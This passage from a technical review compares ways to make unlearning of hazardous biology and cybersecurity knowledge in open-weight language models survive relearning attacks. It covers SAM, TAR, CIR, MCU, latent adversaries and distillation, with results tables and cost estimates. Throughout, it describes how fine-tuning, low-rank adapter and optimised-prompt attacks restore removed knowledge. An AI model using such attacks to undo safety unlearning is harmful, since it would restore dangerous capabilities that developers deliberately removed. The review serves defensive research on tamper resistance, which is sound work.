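$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

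A higher forget loss means the model has regained some of the knowledge, so δ acts as a one-step relearning attack. The training step computes the forget gradient at θ + δ and applies it to the original weights. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of ρ times the gradient's length to the forget loss, which favours weights where that loss is flat and a small change undoes little of the unlearning.

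SAM adds one forward-backward pair on the forget batch. In the units used earlier, this raises the computation for a plain step from six to nine, a factor of 1.5 (about 1.4 with NPO, because of its reference model). With six latent attack steps at layer 4, the factor is 2.75. However, SAM needs more memory because δ contains a number for every weight, which takes 14 gigabytes for a 7B model at two bytes each.

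Fan and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the model on a few forget-set texts. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, and weight averaging, which takes the mean of several checkpoints from late in training. All scores are percentages, and the last four columns give accuracy on WMDP biology.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 texts, 1 epoch | 20 texts, 3 epochs | 60 texts, 1 epoch |
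|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 |
| NPO + random weight noise | 41 | 26 | 35 | 58 | 59 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 57 | 60 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU + SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 |

SAM changed MMLU by between −2 and +3 points. But Sheshadri and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B scored 58% to 60% before unlearning, so NPO and GradDiff had done serious damage even without SAM. SAM helped those two methods most. With RMU, the only base method that kept most of the model's ability, SAM lowered accuracy after relearning by only 3 to 5 points. Fan and colleagues attribute this small gain to RMU training only three layers, while an attacker can change all of them.

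Weight averaging needs no extra passes. It resisted the lightest attack almost as well as SAM and left the model with a higher MMLU score. After three epochs of relearning, however, SAM was 16 points better. SAM's search for a harmful direction in weight space therefore seems to help, but the benefit is clear only under a longer attack.

The paper also reports results for several perturbation budgets ρ, a comparison missing for the latent methods. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, plain NPO had a retain-set score of 34.7, and its verbatim reproduction score returned to 67.5 after relearning. These scores were 35.5 and 58.4 with ρ = 0.01, and 23.9 and 53.0 with ρ = 0.1. The larger budget therefore damaged retained knowledge. Fan and colleagues write that it also prevents effective forgetting, but both of their forget scores are zero before the attack at every ρ.

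Xiao and colleagues tested SAM against a much heavier attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them for up to 100 epochs, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. On WMDP cybersecurity, the protection SAM gave in lighter tests disappeared. The original model scored 57.6%, and relearning brought GA back to 57.0% without SAM and 57.7% with it. The NPO scores were 57.1% and 57.7%.

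### Simulating a whole fine-tuning attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), replaces SAM's single step with a realistic attack. Training starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. At each training step, TAR fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard survived. It then applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original weights, since differentiating through all 64 steps may not be feasible. The same update includes a retain loss.

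Measured in forward-backward pairs, a training step with one 64-step attack takes (64 + 2)/2 = 33 times as much computation as a plain step. The 750 training steps would include 48,000 attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues use a shortcut that samples attacks more efficiently, so the real ratio may be lower, but it is probably still far above the ratio for a six-step latent attack.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Ability here means accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the unlearning target.

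| Knowledge removed | Ability: original / RMU / TAR | WMDP after attacks: RMU / TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 / 65.8 / 54.7 | 64.9 / 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 / 67.6 / 56.5 | 46.0 / 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 / 66.8 / 60.7 | 42.2 / 28.6 |

TAR kept hazardous knowledge close to the guessing rate of 25% after attacks that almost completely reversed RMU. But it reduced general ability by 10.6 points on average, about nine times as much as RMU did. On biology, the loss was 30% of the model's original margin over guessing. Few developers would release such a model if they had an alternative. The protection was also weaker against some attacks unlike those in training, such as those using low-rank adapters or unusual learning rates.

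When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to train a model to raise the attacker's prediction loss, the model did so only for the first few attack steps, and the attacker then recovered. Training for high entropy (spread-out predictions) instead eventually blocked the attacker throughout the 64-step run. Both versions could have appeared robust in a short relearning test. Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU with LAT for only 20 steps.

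### Removing common directions

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because it disrupts representations shared with other knowledge. They computed the weight update that makes a small Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The same update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Much of the update evidently acts on something the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital, and an attacker can repair that by training on other facts.

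Their method, CIR, filters the shared part out. For each token, the gradient update to a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the activation a entering the layer and the gradient g at its output. CIR projects the most common directions out of both before multiplying them:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g\,g)(P_a\,a)^{\top}$$

P_a removes the mean activation and the 24 directions in which activations vary most, and P_g does the same for gradients with 36 directions. What remains should be specific to the fact. The filter reuses the activations and gradients from ordinary training, so it needs no extra passes through the network. The program recalculates the common directions once per epoch. In these experiments, the filter needed up to 48 gigabytes of main memory for storage.

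On one A100 GPU, CIR took 251 seconds to unlearn 112 biology facts and 201 seconds for 165 cybersecurity facts, excluding evaluation. With evaluation, each run took about five minutes. The circuit breaking baseline took 16 and 45 minutes. CIR is fast partly because its forget loss acts on early layers, so training can skip the upper part of the network.

Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowers post-relearning accuracy by over 30 times as much as the best baseline, with a thirtieth of the disruption. The first ratio is so large mainly because the baselines barely lowered accuracy. The second ratio compares stopping limits. CIR stopped when the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, while the baselines could continue until it had risen by 3%. Under the 0.1% limit, no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one point.

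The same paper may explain why so much forgetting is reversible. In 50 unlearning runs, forgetting that occurred before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived fine-tuning, while later forgetting usually did not. If this holds generally, a latent adversary that lowers MMLU by a point may be adding mostly reversible forgetting. However, the researchers found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it needs testing on new runs.

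Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues' own method, removes common directions from the loss instead of the gradient. It projects the mean and the leading directions out of the activations, then calculates the forget loss on what remains. Their analysis of a simplified, linearised model predicts that relearning restores a fraction

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

of the change along direction k after T attack steps, where σ_k² is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of another's variance, an attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to restore it equally. MCU tries to put the forgetting in those slow directions.

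The table gives their cybersecurity results on Llama-3.1-8B. MLP Breaking is Sondej and Yang's forget loss, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP before relearning | WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + SAM | 52.7 | 28.3 | 53.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
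| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 64.4 | 24.7 | 49.2 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

(The paper also lists MLP Breaking with SAM alone, but all five scores in that row match its row for historical dates exactly. At least one of the two is probably a copying error.)

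CIR accounts for nearly all of the 11-point improvement in MMLU, though the improvement partly reflects a poor baseline, because plain RMU did unusually heavy damage in this experiment. The gain in robustness is harder to dismiss, since relearning recovered about 90% of what plain RMU had removed, but only 45% with CIR and MCU together.

Adding MCU alone to RMU helps little, lowering accuracy after relearning by less than a point while also lowering MMLU by 3.5 points. MCU helps more when added to CIR, and the benefit remains when both versions have forgotten equally. At matched checkpoints with MLP Breaking, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology, although it needed more training steps. It also reduced the cybersecurity score after relearning on Gemma2-9B (from 30.3% to 24.3%) and Qwen3-8B (from 41.7% to 36.4%).

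Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefit as limited and inconsistent, but CIR with SAM had the lowest cybersecurity score after relearning, 28.5%. On biology, adding SAM made CIR slightly worse, raising the score from 29.7% to 31.4%, while MCU lowered it to 26.4%. A weight-space adversary may therefore help once the gradient is clean, but the evidence is mixed.

None of these experiments included a latent adversary. The nearest comparison is RMU on Zephyr-7B, where adding LAT lowered biology accuracy after relearning by 7.3 points and MMLU by 1.2. CIR and MCU lowered the cybersecurity score after a far longer attack by 11.3 points and raised MMLU. This comparison favours CIR but is not conclusive, because the models, topics and forget texts all differ.

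### A direct comparison on TOFU

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, compared a latent adversary with alternatives. They unlearned 10% of TOFU's authors from Llama-3.2-1B with NPO and several NPO variants. For the relearning attack, they fine-tuned each model on 20 forget-set examples and measured ROUGE-L on other examples from that set. The first column below averages four measures of memorization before the attack.

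| Method | Memory of forget set | Utility | After relearning, adapters | After relearning, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.348 | 0.342 |
| NPO + latent adversary | 0.298 | 0.336 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| NPO + random activation noise | 0.277 | 0.323 | 0.366 | 0.357 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 0.300 | 0.338 | 0.349 | 0.339 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.762 | 0.599 | 0.414 | 0.401 |

The latent adversary lowered the scores after relearning by about half a point, which is too little to matter, and it appears to have had almost no other effect. Its results are nearly the same as those of weight averaging, a completely different technique, and its memory score is within 0.002 of plain NPO's. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on RWKU, by contrast, adding an adversary to NPO lowered the forget score by at least 19 more points every time. The attack in Yin and colleagues' runs may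 have been too weak, so their result is poor evidence against latent adversaries in general, but it does show that adding one with unsuitable settings can waste computation.

SAM has a similar problem here. Its high memory score shows that the model hardly unlearned, which also explains its high utility.

Random noise augmentation, which adds noise to the activations without attack steps, slightly improved forgetting and utility in this test but made relearning easier. Yuan and colleagues also found that unoptimised noise improved forgetting, but better initial forgetting is different from resistance to an attacker who changes the weights.

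Yin and colleagues think all these additions fail because NPO's gradient still shrinks once an answer becomes unlikely. Their method, Margin Calibration, briefly trains the finished model with a term that keeps lowering the answer's probability relative to its strongest competitor until it matches the level in a model that never learned the answer. This lowered NPO's score after adapter relearning from 0.348 to 0.246. Starting from NPO with the latent adversary gave 0.247, so the adversary added nothing. Margin Calibration also lowered average utility over 14 base methods from 0.27 to 0.11. For 11 of the 14, MMLU stayed within three points on the 3B and 8B models, which suggests that much of the lost utility is on facts close to the forgotten ones.

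### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation trains another network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The developer then discards the unlearned weights, along with any knowledge they still held that no longer showed in the outputs. This can make unlearning harder to reverse, but it takes far more computation than the changes to a training step described above, except perhaps TAR.

Each token needs a forward pass through the teacher and a forward and a backward pass through the student. For two 8B models, this takes about 64 billion arithmetic operations. A billion tokens would take roughly 115 hours on an A100 running at half its peak speed, compared with about four minutes for CIR's run on biology. This adds little computation for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway, perhaps to make a smaller one. The student also reproduces the teacher's mistakes, so damage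 from careless unlearning carries over.

### Is the latent adversary worth its cost?

The table below lists the additions. Computation is estimated relative to a plain training step, and a blank means the figure is unavailable. The attacks differ greatly in strength, so scores after relearning are comparable only within a row.

| Addition | Base method and test | Computation per step | Change in ability, points | Score after relearning |
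|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversary, Sheshadri and colleagues | RMU, biology | about 10 | −1.2 MMLU | 50.3 → 43.0 |
| Latent adversary, Yin and colleagues | NPO, TOFU | | +3.6 utility | 34.8 → 34.2 |
| Random activation noise, Yin and colleagues | NPO, TOFU | about 1 | +2.3 utility | 34.8 → 36.6 |
| SAM, Fan and colleagues | NPO, biology | about 1.4 | −2 MMLU | 63 → 55 |
| Weight averaging, Fan and colleagues | NPO, biology | about 1 | +2 MMLU | 63 → 60 |
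| TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues | Compared with RMU, biology | up to about 33 | −11.1 MMLU | 64.9 → 35.2 |
| CIR, Xiao and colleagues | RMU, cybersecurity | about 1 | +11.3 MMLU | 54.6 → 50.5 |
| CIR and MCU, Xiao and colleagues | RMU, cybersecurity | about 1 | +11.9 MMLU | 54.6 → 43.3 |
| Distillation | | | | |

The best argument for a latent adversary is that it trains against prompt attacks, the only kind most users can make. In the Harry Potter experiment, it reduced leaks under most of these attacks. The tests of TAR and CIR covered only fine-tuning attacks. A very selective method might also miss other phrasings of the same fact. In Sondej and Yang's example, the plain update against the English sentence about Paris weakened the Russian version by only 16% and the Portuguese by 4%. They conclude that unlearning would have to include other languages too.

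A latent adversary also works with many forget losses and needs little memory. These are weaker arguments for using one, because SAM works with the same losses and CIR can filter the gradient of any of them. SAM may also be able to replace a latent adversary as a defence against adversarial prompts. In Fan and colleagues' tests, optimised prompts recovered a good deal of the knowledge that plain NPO had removed, but none of the knowledge removed by NPO with SAM or random weight noise.

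The case for using a latent adversary against relearning is weak. Its best result comes from a 20-step attack, it made no difference in the only direct comparison, and it takes more computation than SAM or CIR. It also has more settings that can be chosen badly. CIR's results barely changed when Sondej and Yang removed between 12 and 48 directions, whereas the effect of a latent attack depends on the combination of its layer, norm budget and number of steps. CIR is the better place to start for a developer who plans to release a model's weights.

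One training step could include both the adversary and CIR, because the adversary changes the activations at which the model computes the forget loss, while CIR filters the resulting gradient. To test whether the adversary still adds anything once the update is selective, one could run RMU with LAT, with CIR and with both, stop each run at the same forget score, and then apply Xiao and colleagues' 100-epoch attack.
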